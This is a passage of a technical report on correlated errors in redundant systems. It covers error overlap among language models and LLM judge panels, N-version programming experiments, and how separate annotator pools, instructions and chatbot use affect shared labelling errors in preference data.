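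More accurate models had more overlap in their errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the Helm pairs, which puts the overlap at about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points.

Part of this overlap comes from the questions. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and the questions that an accurate model gets wrong may be those where one wrong option is especially tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used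 the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to one wrong answer, and subtracted the agreement this would produce. Some excess agreement remained. The correction is useful for finding pairs that are unusually alike, but it should not be applied when judging an ensemble, because errors caused by a shared tempting option harm a vote as much as any other shared errors.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Shared supervision could be a reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The models in the study are at least two generations old, but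 newer ones also share many errors.

The most direct evidence on voting comes from panels of judges, language models that assess other models' answers or label data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, whose majority choice served as the gold label. Mean phi was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. To check whether difficult items caused the overlap, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. Mean phi fell to 0.06, so difficulty of that kind explains only a small part of the overlap.

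Hossain and colleagues gave five small open-weight models two prompts each, making ten judges, and had them choose the better response in 1,133 preference pairs. Together, the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges on 400 such pairs. A third study, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported stated attributes such as colour or weight.

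| Panel | Items | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 1,000 sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 1,133 preference pairs | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 400 preference pairs | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Seven models, three prompts each (Scarinci and colleagues) | 12,726 products | 0.36 | about 2.6 |

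The small models make a worse panel than the frontier models, even though their errors appear more independent. On the 400 pairs that both groups judged, the majority of the ten small models was right 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong, while the majority of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time. The small models averaged 63% accuracy individually, and much of their apparent independence comes from random error of the kind in the worked example.

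Using different models seems to improve accuracy more than using different prompts. With three judges, Scarinci and colleagues reached 91.8% accuracy using three model families with one prompt each, and 89.9% using one family with three prompts.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were also highly correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.77. This figure depends on how far each forecast was off, so it is not comparable with phi, which is calculated only from whether each answer was right or wrong.

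### When every member fails together

Chen showed that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all members of an ensemble fail together. A simple proof uses two ensembles of three models answering yes/no questions, with four equally common kinds of item.

| Kind of item | Ensemble 1: models A, B, C | Ensemble 2: models A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | wrong, wrong, wrong |
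| 2 | right, wrong, wrong | wrong, right, right |
| 3 | wrong, right, wrong | right, wrong, right |
| 4 | wrong, wrong, right | right, right, wrong |

In both ensembles, each model is right half the time, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the items. Phi is therefore zero for every pair, and the effective number of members is three. But a unanimous answer is always right in ensemble 1 and always wrong in ensemble 2. Every statistic calculated from pairs is the same for both ensembles, so anyone relying on unanimous answers has to check how often those answers are wrong.

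Researchers often model shared errors with a Gaussian copula, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does. The copula assigns each model a hidden score on every question, drawn from a bell curve, and treats the answer as wrong if the score is below a threshold. Correlation between the hidden scores produces shared errors. Chen found that this worked for pairs but increasingly underestimated joint failure as the ensemble grew, which is why the prediction for all 67 models was too low.

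The calculation is also easy to get wrong. The hidden scores in Chen's data had a correlation of 0.78, but phi was 0.53. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used phi in place of the hidden correlation, which made joint failure look 32 times as frequent as predicted, rather than about 2.5 times.

When a question has several wrong answers, judges can all be wrong without giving the same answer. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on about one item in 25,000. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, including the 290 they got right, so they agreed on the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels, and a reader would have seen the disagreement. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time (290 of 319).

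The panel in *SynthAVE* had a similar effective number, yet an expert who checked 100 of its unanimous answers overturned none. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the sample included only answers that matched the label from the program that generated the data. Even so, the contrast with Kohli's 9.1% shows that the effective number is a poor predictor of unanimous error across tasks.

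Models that rarely all fail on the same question can still produce a poor majority vote. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

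Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave 18 models 79 graduate-level science questions without the answer options, and ten questions were missed by all 18. When the same questions came with four options, no question was missed by every model. Lucky guesses are one likely reason. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often the models in an ensemble would fail together on open-ended work.

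Counting unanimous errors directly takes many items because these errors are fairly rare. Suppose a developer hopes a new label source has cut them from 5% of items to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 900 gold-labelled items for each ensemble if the two ensembles answer separate samples. To learn only how often one ensemble's unanimous answers are wrong, the developer needs to label just a random sample of those answers.

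### When the gold labels are wrong

All these measures use gold labels as the correct answers, so when a label is wrong, two models that answer correctly can appear to share an error. If both models make the same mistake as the label, their shared error is not counted.

A few wrong gold labels can greatly inflate the measured correlation between accurate models' errors. Suppose several models are each right on 95% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, but 3% of the gold labels are wrong at random. Measured phi is 0.33 instead of 0, and three such models all appear wrong on 2.6% of items instead of 0.01%. If the models are only 65% accurate, the same bad labels raise phi to just 0.01, because the models' own errors far outnumber those in the gold labels.

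Errors in the reference labels matter for the results on frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues reversed between 1% and 10% of their reference labels at random and found that the mean correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But they report this check for the weak ten-judge panel, where label errors should have little effect. For judges with a measured accuracy of 92%, wrong reference labels on 4% of pairs would produce a correlation of about 0.43 even if the judges' own errors were independent. Label errors could therefore account for much of the frontier models' correlation of 0.56. An expert review of the pairs on which all three models contradicted the reference would help to show how much.

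Another problem is that Kohli's gold labels follow the majority of 100 people, which can be narrow. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, where a judge that sides with a large minority still counts as wrong. This may explain some of the 51 joint failures. However, about half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that gold label, so the judges also seem to share a real bias.

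In *SynthAVE*, the gold labels depended partly on the judges. Whenever the panel's majority matched the generating program's label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label, and no person looked at 86% of the products. Errors that the program and the panel shared therefore mostly counted as correct answers. An expert checked 400 labels accepted this way and overturned 3%.

When Kim and colleagues scored the leaderboard answers using one model's answers as the gold labels, less accurate models appeared better than they were, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the labels.

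For open-ended answers, the marking rule can matter as much as the labels. Five language models marked the answers to Chen's free-response science questions. When an answer needed approval from a majority of the markers, all 18 models failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. That figure drops to 3.8% if one marker's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve.

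## Why teams that work apart still fail on the same cases

The simplest way to give models different errors is to have separate teams produce their labels. Software engineers have tried the same approach with programs since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all N versions on every input and uses the majority output. Because of its cost, the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls. Language models have since made code cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

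The method could be very effective if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 graduate students and final-year undergraduates, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter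 the same faults out of every program.

Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, already tested on several million cases. The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently at these failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, which is 100 standard deviations above that. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level they used. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

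Distance and differences in experience did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. The error correlation between the two programs was 0.59. A program by an Irvine programmer with more than ten years of professional experience also failed on some of the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none.

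About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions of the program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

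Separation still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Results also varied a lot around the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

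### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, each written in a different language, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

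Knight and Leveson answered that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their experiment, many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code, but affected the same inputs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence.

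Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence, because their critics offered no statistical test with a different result. We can be less certain how much failures would overlap among professional programmers, because all of these experiments used students.

The UCLA figures also point to a possible problem with relying on better testing. Two of the 11 faults found after acceptance were identical, compared with 2 of the 82 found earlier. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that debugging mostly removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the shared ones behind.

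Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Independence is easier to study in labelling, because annotators make mistakes often enough that a few hundred items with gold labels can reveal a strong overlap in their mistakes.

### How varying difficulty creates correlation

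Programs can fail on the same inputs even if no team has influenced another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this can happen just because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a team chosen at random produces a program that fails on input x. If two teams work separately, their failures on that particular input are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, we average this over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

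$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The second is the excess, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two teams each fail 1% of the time on the same 90% of inputs and 50% of the time on the other 10%. Their average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.35% of inputs, the square of that average. The variance of the failure rate across inputs adds 2.16 percentage points, so both fail on 2.51% of inputs, about seven times as many.

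| | Every input equally hard | 90% of inputs at 1%, 10% at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One team fails | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Two teams both fail | 0.35% | 2.51% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.39 |
| Majority of three teams fails | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Majority of a very large number fails | 0% | 5.0% |

The teams' failures are correlated because one team's failure is evidence that the input was hard. If a team has failed, there is an 85% chance that the input was one of the hard ones, so the chance that a second team also fails rises from 5.9% to 42.5%.

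The correlation between teams' failures depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, not on its average. Teams that failed half the time on every input would fail independently, whereas reliable teams with a few hard inputs can have strongly correlated failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, it takes 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, when five would be enough if failures were independent.

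If most teams fail on the hard inputs, adding teams eventually makes the vote worse, as Eckhardt and Lee also found. If the failure rate on the hard inputs is 60% instead of 50%, a single team fails on 6.9% of all inputs, a majority of three on 6.5%, of seven on 7.1%, and of a very large number on 10%.

Large annotator pools have the same problem. If 60% of annotators would mislabel an item, a pool of 101 deciding by majority vote gets it wrong about 98% of the time. Two such pools with no members in common are both wrong about 96% of the time.

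### Teams that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both teams come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team uses method A and the other method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

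The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, zero if there is no linear relation between their difficulties, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods could in principle do better than independent ones.

Suppose each of two methods fails 50% of the time on the 10% of inputs that are hard for it, and 1% of the time on the rest. How often both fail on the same input then depends on how many hard inputs they share.

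| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both teams fail | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs are hard) | 2.51% | 0.39 |
| 5% | 1.31% | 0.17 |
| 1% (as many as chance would give) | 0.35% | 0 |
| None | 0.11% | −0.04 |

Each team is equally accurate in the first and last rows, but joint failures are 23 times rarer in the last. Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the worst case is when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

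Real methods rarely differ so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Reducing a positive covariance is therefore a more realistic goal than achieving a negative one.

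Random errors also lower the correlation here without making shared failures rarer. If method B failed at random on half of all inputs, a team using method A and a team using method B would both fail on 2.95% of inputs, compared with 2.51% for two teams using method A.

Whether diversity helps also depends on how people use the answers. Suppose a set of yes/no questions includes three hard kinds, each making up 10% of the set. Method A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the first and third, and C on the second and third. A majority vote of the three is wrong on 30% of the questions, compared with 20% for any one method. But the three are never all wrong, so a person who checked every disagreement would catch every error. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, spreading versions evenly across the available methods is best for systems that fail only when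 all versions fail. They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three votes.

### What this means for labelling

Two annotator pools with different members but the same guideline, screen and task resemble two teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Separating them prevents copying, but both still find the same items hard. New people reduce the overlap only if they find different items hard, and the programmers did not, despite their different universities and levels of experience. Giving each pool a different method can change which items it finds hard.

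A padded answer that wrongly names Venus as the planet with the shortest year may fool annotators who choose the better response on a general impression. Annotators who must check each factual claim against an encyclopaedia would probably catch the mistake, though they may do worse on questions the encyclopaedia does not cover. If one reward model learns from each group, the two models are more likely to disagree about the answer than if both groups had judged by impression.

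Separating teams can also make errors in their shared instructions harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Annotators who cannot discuss a guideline with the people who wrote it may likewise follow a bad instruction for longer.

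Changing the method helps only if it also changes which cases are hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a recent preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues combined programs written by AI coding agents, using 12 models, five programming languages and three prompting strategies on 224 problems. The benefit of combining programs depended far more on the choice of models than on the language or the prompt, and a majority vote of five programs achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have allowed.

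In the other preprint, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 programs from Knight and Leveson's original specification. Shared failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a factor of three. For the students' programs, voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. The comparison is rough because the gain from voting also depends on how reliable the individual programs are.

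### Do the same results count against human reviewers?

Ghanem argues that human review of AI output can still be safer than review by another model, even if people who work apart make the same mistakes. An error gets through when the AI system makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the risk depends on the covariance between the system's difficulty function and the reviewer's, not on the overlap between one person's mistakes and another's. People and models learn in different ways from different material, so Ghanem expects this covariance to be lower than the covariance between two models.

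The evidence for this is indirect. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a classifier affect people far less than they affect other models, and only under severe time pressure. This shows that people and models can fail differently, but it is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Ghanem accepts that the overlap has to be measured, and proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the system's own errors with how often the same reviewer misses errors planted independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the system's errors get through three times as often as they would if the reviewer and the system failed independently.

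The review procedure can also remove any existing independence. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before reading it.

Ghanem's answer is weaker for reward models, because reward models learn from human judgments. If the annotators preferred padded answers, a reviewer who also judges by general impression may well prefer them too. A reviewer who looks up the length of Venus's year is much less likely to repeat the annotators' mistake.

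## Labels from separate groups of annotators

Two groups of annotators can have no members in common and still work as a single label source. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, both experts and ordinary crowdworkers judged every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups came from one recruitment platform, Prolific, and did the same task in English. Annotators counted as experts because of their education, so a mistake with any other cause, such as a misleading instruction, can affect both groups.

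### What two pools can have in common

| What both pools share | Mistake it can pass to both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The same people, or people with the same habits, work in both pools | Use different platforms and look for people with accounts on both |
| Expertise | Nobody notices an error that only a specialist would recognise | Put specialists in one pool |
| Language and country | Both pools misread an idiom or treat one country's customs as universal | Recruit native speakers in different countries |
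| Written instructions | Both pools follow the same misleading rule | Have different people write each guideline |
| Example labels | Both pools copy the habits of whoever labelled the examples | Use different examples, labelled by different people |
| Interface | A screen that hides the end of a long response hides the same errors from everyone | Have one pool compare responses side by side and the other score each one alone |
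| Software help | Both pools follow the same model's suggestions | Give the pools different tools, or give one pool none |

Separate instructions can lead the two pools of annotators to judge different things. If one guideline asks for brevity and the other for detail, for example, disagreement between the pools can't be used to find errors. Both guidelines should set the same goal, such as finding the answer that helps the user more, and differ only in how annotators pursue it.

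Language is easy to overlook because so much preference data is in English. HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs, used roughly 1,000 Scale AI crowdworkers, all fluent in English and based in the United States. A developer who combined HelpSteer2 with MultiPref would have two recruiters and two labelling tasks, but only English speakers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that raters' culture and experience can change subjective judgments drastically. Pools in different countries may therefore make different mistakes, but the paper does not measure this difference. It also notes that reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so a second pool of ordinary crowdworkers may add more random error than new information.

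### Bias from instructions and examples

The clearest evidence that instructions carry bias predates ChatGPT. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets whose questions crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one word pattern, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In a dataset about how long events last, all the examples used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. Sometimes the workers amplified the pattern, as in the dataset Quoref, where 36% of the examples but about 59% of the workers' questions asked "What is the name" or something close to it.

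For two of the datasets, the researchers compared questions written with and without examples. The patterns were much rarer without examples, so the subject matter alone does not explain them.

Models that learned from such data did worse on questions without the pattern. On six datasets, a small version of T5 trained only on questions with the pattern scored 52.6 out of 100 on similar questions and 44.0 on the rest. A larger version scored 54.5 and 50.0. Today's models are far larger, so the effect may be weaker in them.

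Annotators of preference pairs can't copy phrases, because they choose between finished responses, but they can adopt the same standard for judging them. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, three expert annotators judged whether each response was correct. The share of unanimous judgments rose from 61% to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions, partly by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions.

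If the annotators err independently, such a rise means that each one's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%. But a new rule that led everyone to the same verdict on 36% of the items, right or wrong, would raise agreement by the same amount even if nothing changed on the others. The agreement rate alone cannot show which happened.

Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample of examples. This turns some of the shared bias into individual bias. A developer with two pools can also have different people choose and label each pool's examples.

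### Models that learn particular annotators

A few annotators often produce much of a dataset, and a model can learn their habits along with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, one person had written 24% of the examples.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018. Adding the writer's identity to each OpenBookQA question raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also identify the most productive writer quite reliably from the text alone. The researchers then tested it on five groups of questions, each written by five people whose work was not in the training data. Accuracy on each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size.

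To check whether some writers asked harder questions, the researchers moved part of a productive writer's work into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and a second dataset, so much of the difficulty had come from the writer's unfamiliar habits. In the third dataset, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, accuracy changed only marginally.

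These results, too, concern people who write text. In a preference pair, a language model has usually written both responses, so annotators' habits show only in which response they choose. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 examples each on average, and HelpSteer2's about 75, but a few people could still have done most of the work. If one person supplied 24% of the labels in each of two pools, and items were assigned at random, about 6% of items would get both labels from that person.

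Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on data from annotators who did not contribute to its training data. This is simple with two pools of annotators, because each pool's labels can test a model trained on the other's.

### Annotators who consult a language model

If annotators in both pools ask the same chatbot for help, both sets of labels come partly from the same source. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) put the share on Prolific at about a third.

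In a second experiment, with 720 workers on Prolific, the estimated share was 28% without restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which made it hard to copy. Summaries that a classifier attributed to language models were more alike than human ones, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1%. They also kept more of the abstracts' key terms, so they would tend to do better in a quality check.

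Newer figures for language model use vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and found signs that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer. Asking participants not to use AI brought suspected use to zero in a group of 50 on Prolific. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality.

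No participant used an AI agent that operates a web browser, but such agents were not yet widely available, so these figures may already be too low. Xu and Malkin also tested agents from three companies on surveys, and the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer.

Some researchers who collect text from crowdworkers have noticed that responses written with language models resemble each other. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers reported seeing responses from language models, and 14 of those 44 mentioned high similarity between workers' responses as a sign of it. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in studies from after 2022 than in earlier ones.

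All these estimates are for written answers. A preference label is a single click, which leaves no text to analyse, so the estimates do not show how many annotators ask a chatbot which response is better. We can still calculate the effect if we assume that annotators and the chatbot are each wrong on 25% of pairs, that their errors are independent, and that the chatbot gives everyone the same answer. The error correlation between labels from the two pools is then the share of chatbot labels in one pool multiplied by the share in the other.

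| Chatbot's share of labels in pool 1 | Chatbot's share of labels in pool 2 | Both labels wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 7.9% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 80% | 18.3% | 0.64 |

If one pool of annotators mostly avoids chatbots, the correlation between the pools stays low, even if the other pool relies on them heavily. The choice of platform may matter more than the number of annotators.

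### Ordinary and expert annotators on the same pairs

MultiPref suits a comparison of annotator pools because two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. It counts 227 annotators in total, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 189.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.268, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2, they found disagreement in 24% of pairs and a kappa of 0.389. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between responses. Because they also worked for a different company than MultiPref's annotators and judged different pairs, we cannot attribute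 the higher agreement to the scoring method.

These figures combine all the annotators, so they do not separate agreement between two experts, between two crowdworkers, or between an expert and a crowdworker. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how errors correlate against gold labels, and four opinions about a pair do not supply a gold label. None of the other annotator studies above measures that correlation between pools either. This evidence therefore does not show how separate pools affect shared error, which matters most for an ensemble.

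The individual labels would at least reveal how much the pools differ. For a given pair, let p_E be the share of all experts who would prefer the first response and p_C the share of all crowdworkers who would. If we leave out ties and assume that people judge separately, the average squared difference between the two shares is

$$E[(p_E - p_C)^2] = \frac{W_E + W_C}{2} - B$$

Here W_E is how often two experts agree, W_C is how often two crowdworkers agree, and B is how often an expert and a crowdworker agree. Suppose members of the same pool agree 68% of the time. If members of different pools agree 66% of the time, the typical gap between the pools is √0.02, or 14 percentage points. If they agree 58% of the time, the gap is 32 points. If they also agree 68% of the time, there is no gap, and using the second pool is like adding more annotators from the first.

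Even splits provide a quicker check. Four annotators can split two against two in three ways, and only one of these puts both experts on the same side. If expertise makes no difference, the experts will oppose the crowdworkers in a third of the even splits.

A higher share would show that the pools differ, but the difference could be that one pool is more careless. If, in every pair, 90% of experts and 60% of crowdworkers prefer the better response, the experts oppose the crowdworkers in 61% of the even splits, even though the crowdworkers differ from the experts only in making more random errors.

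Experts are also expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* offered its experts $250 an hour, while Xu and Malkin paid crowdworkers $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. Developers can limit the cost by having both pools label a shared sample of pairs for comparison and splitting the remaining pairs between them. But dividing a fixed budget between two pools leaves fewer labels for each model.

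### Error, ambiguity or different values

Two pools may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the prompt is ambiguous, or because the annotators want different things from an answer. Zhang and colleagues give several examples. One user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in character and the other acts like a server waiting for a command, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Another user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the responses differ mainly in length, at 356 and 53 words. A third asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators may disagree about whether the model should answer at all.

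The researchers examined samples of disagreements from both datasets and classified their causes. A disagreement could have more than one cause, and these are the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
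| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors were thus a factor in only a minority of disagreements. They may still be common, because a mistake that every annotator overlooks causes no disagreement and cannot appear in the table. The classification is also rough, since three of the researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6) when they classified the same cases.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators, so they do not all share the same preference for long answers. Two pools with different preferences could therefore produce reward models that weight length differently. The models would then be more likely to disagree about a padded wrong answer, even if neither pool had noticed the factual error.

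Some disagreement arises because individual annotators are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own preference judgments after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this result if each judgment departed from the person's settled preference 20% of the time. People repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first called strong, but only 58.6% of those they had called slight. The sample is very small, but it suggests that two pools of annotators would often disagree even if their members had identical views.

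A developer needs to know why the labels disagree because each cause calls for a different response. If one pool of annotators is wrong, the disagreement is a useful warning. If the request is ambiguous, the model could ask what the user meant. If the pools have different values, the developer must decide whose judgment counts before treating either label as an error.

Merging the pools' labels hides all of this. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, using either the majority label or every individual label. These models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. When the researchers used a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement, it ranked a strongly disputed pair as more contentious than another pair 44 to 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that predicted a range of scores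 for each response ranked them correctly 62% of the time, without losing accuracy in predicting preferences.

### NUTMEG gives each group its own correct label

Older methods for combining labels assume that each item has one correct label and treat every departure from it as an error. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead allow a different correct label for each group of annotators. Their statistical model assumes that labels arise in three steps:

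1. Each group has its own correct label for each item. Before any labels arrive, every possible label is equally likely.
2. On each item, an annotator either tries to answer correctly or does not. How often they try varies from person to person.
3. Those who try always give their group's correct label. Those who do not try pick a label according to personal habit, whatever the item is.

From the labels and the annotators' groups, the method estimates how often each person tries and what each group's correct label probably is.

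Suppose that annotators try 80% of the time and otherwise guess between two options, A and B, so each gives their group's correct label 90% of the time. Three experts choose A and two crowdworkers choose B. A method that assumes one correct label for everyone would put the probability of A at 90% and treat both crowdworkers as mistaken. NUTMEG would put the probability that A is correct for the experts at over 99%, and the probability that B is correct for the crowdworkers at about 99%.

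If only one crowdworker had answered, NUTMEG would still assign a 90% probability to B being the crowdworkers' correct label, although the answer could be a misclick. Small groups therefore need many labels per item. In simulations with 150 annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's correct label 92% of the time when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy.

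Ivey and colleagues also used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with groups based on age, gender, race and education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on labels from older methods. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference.

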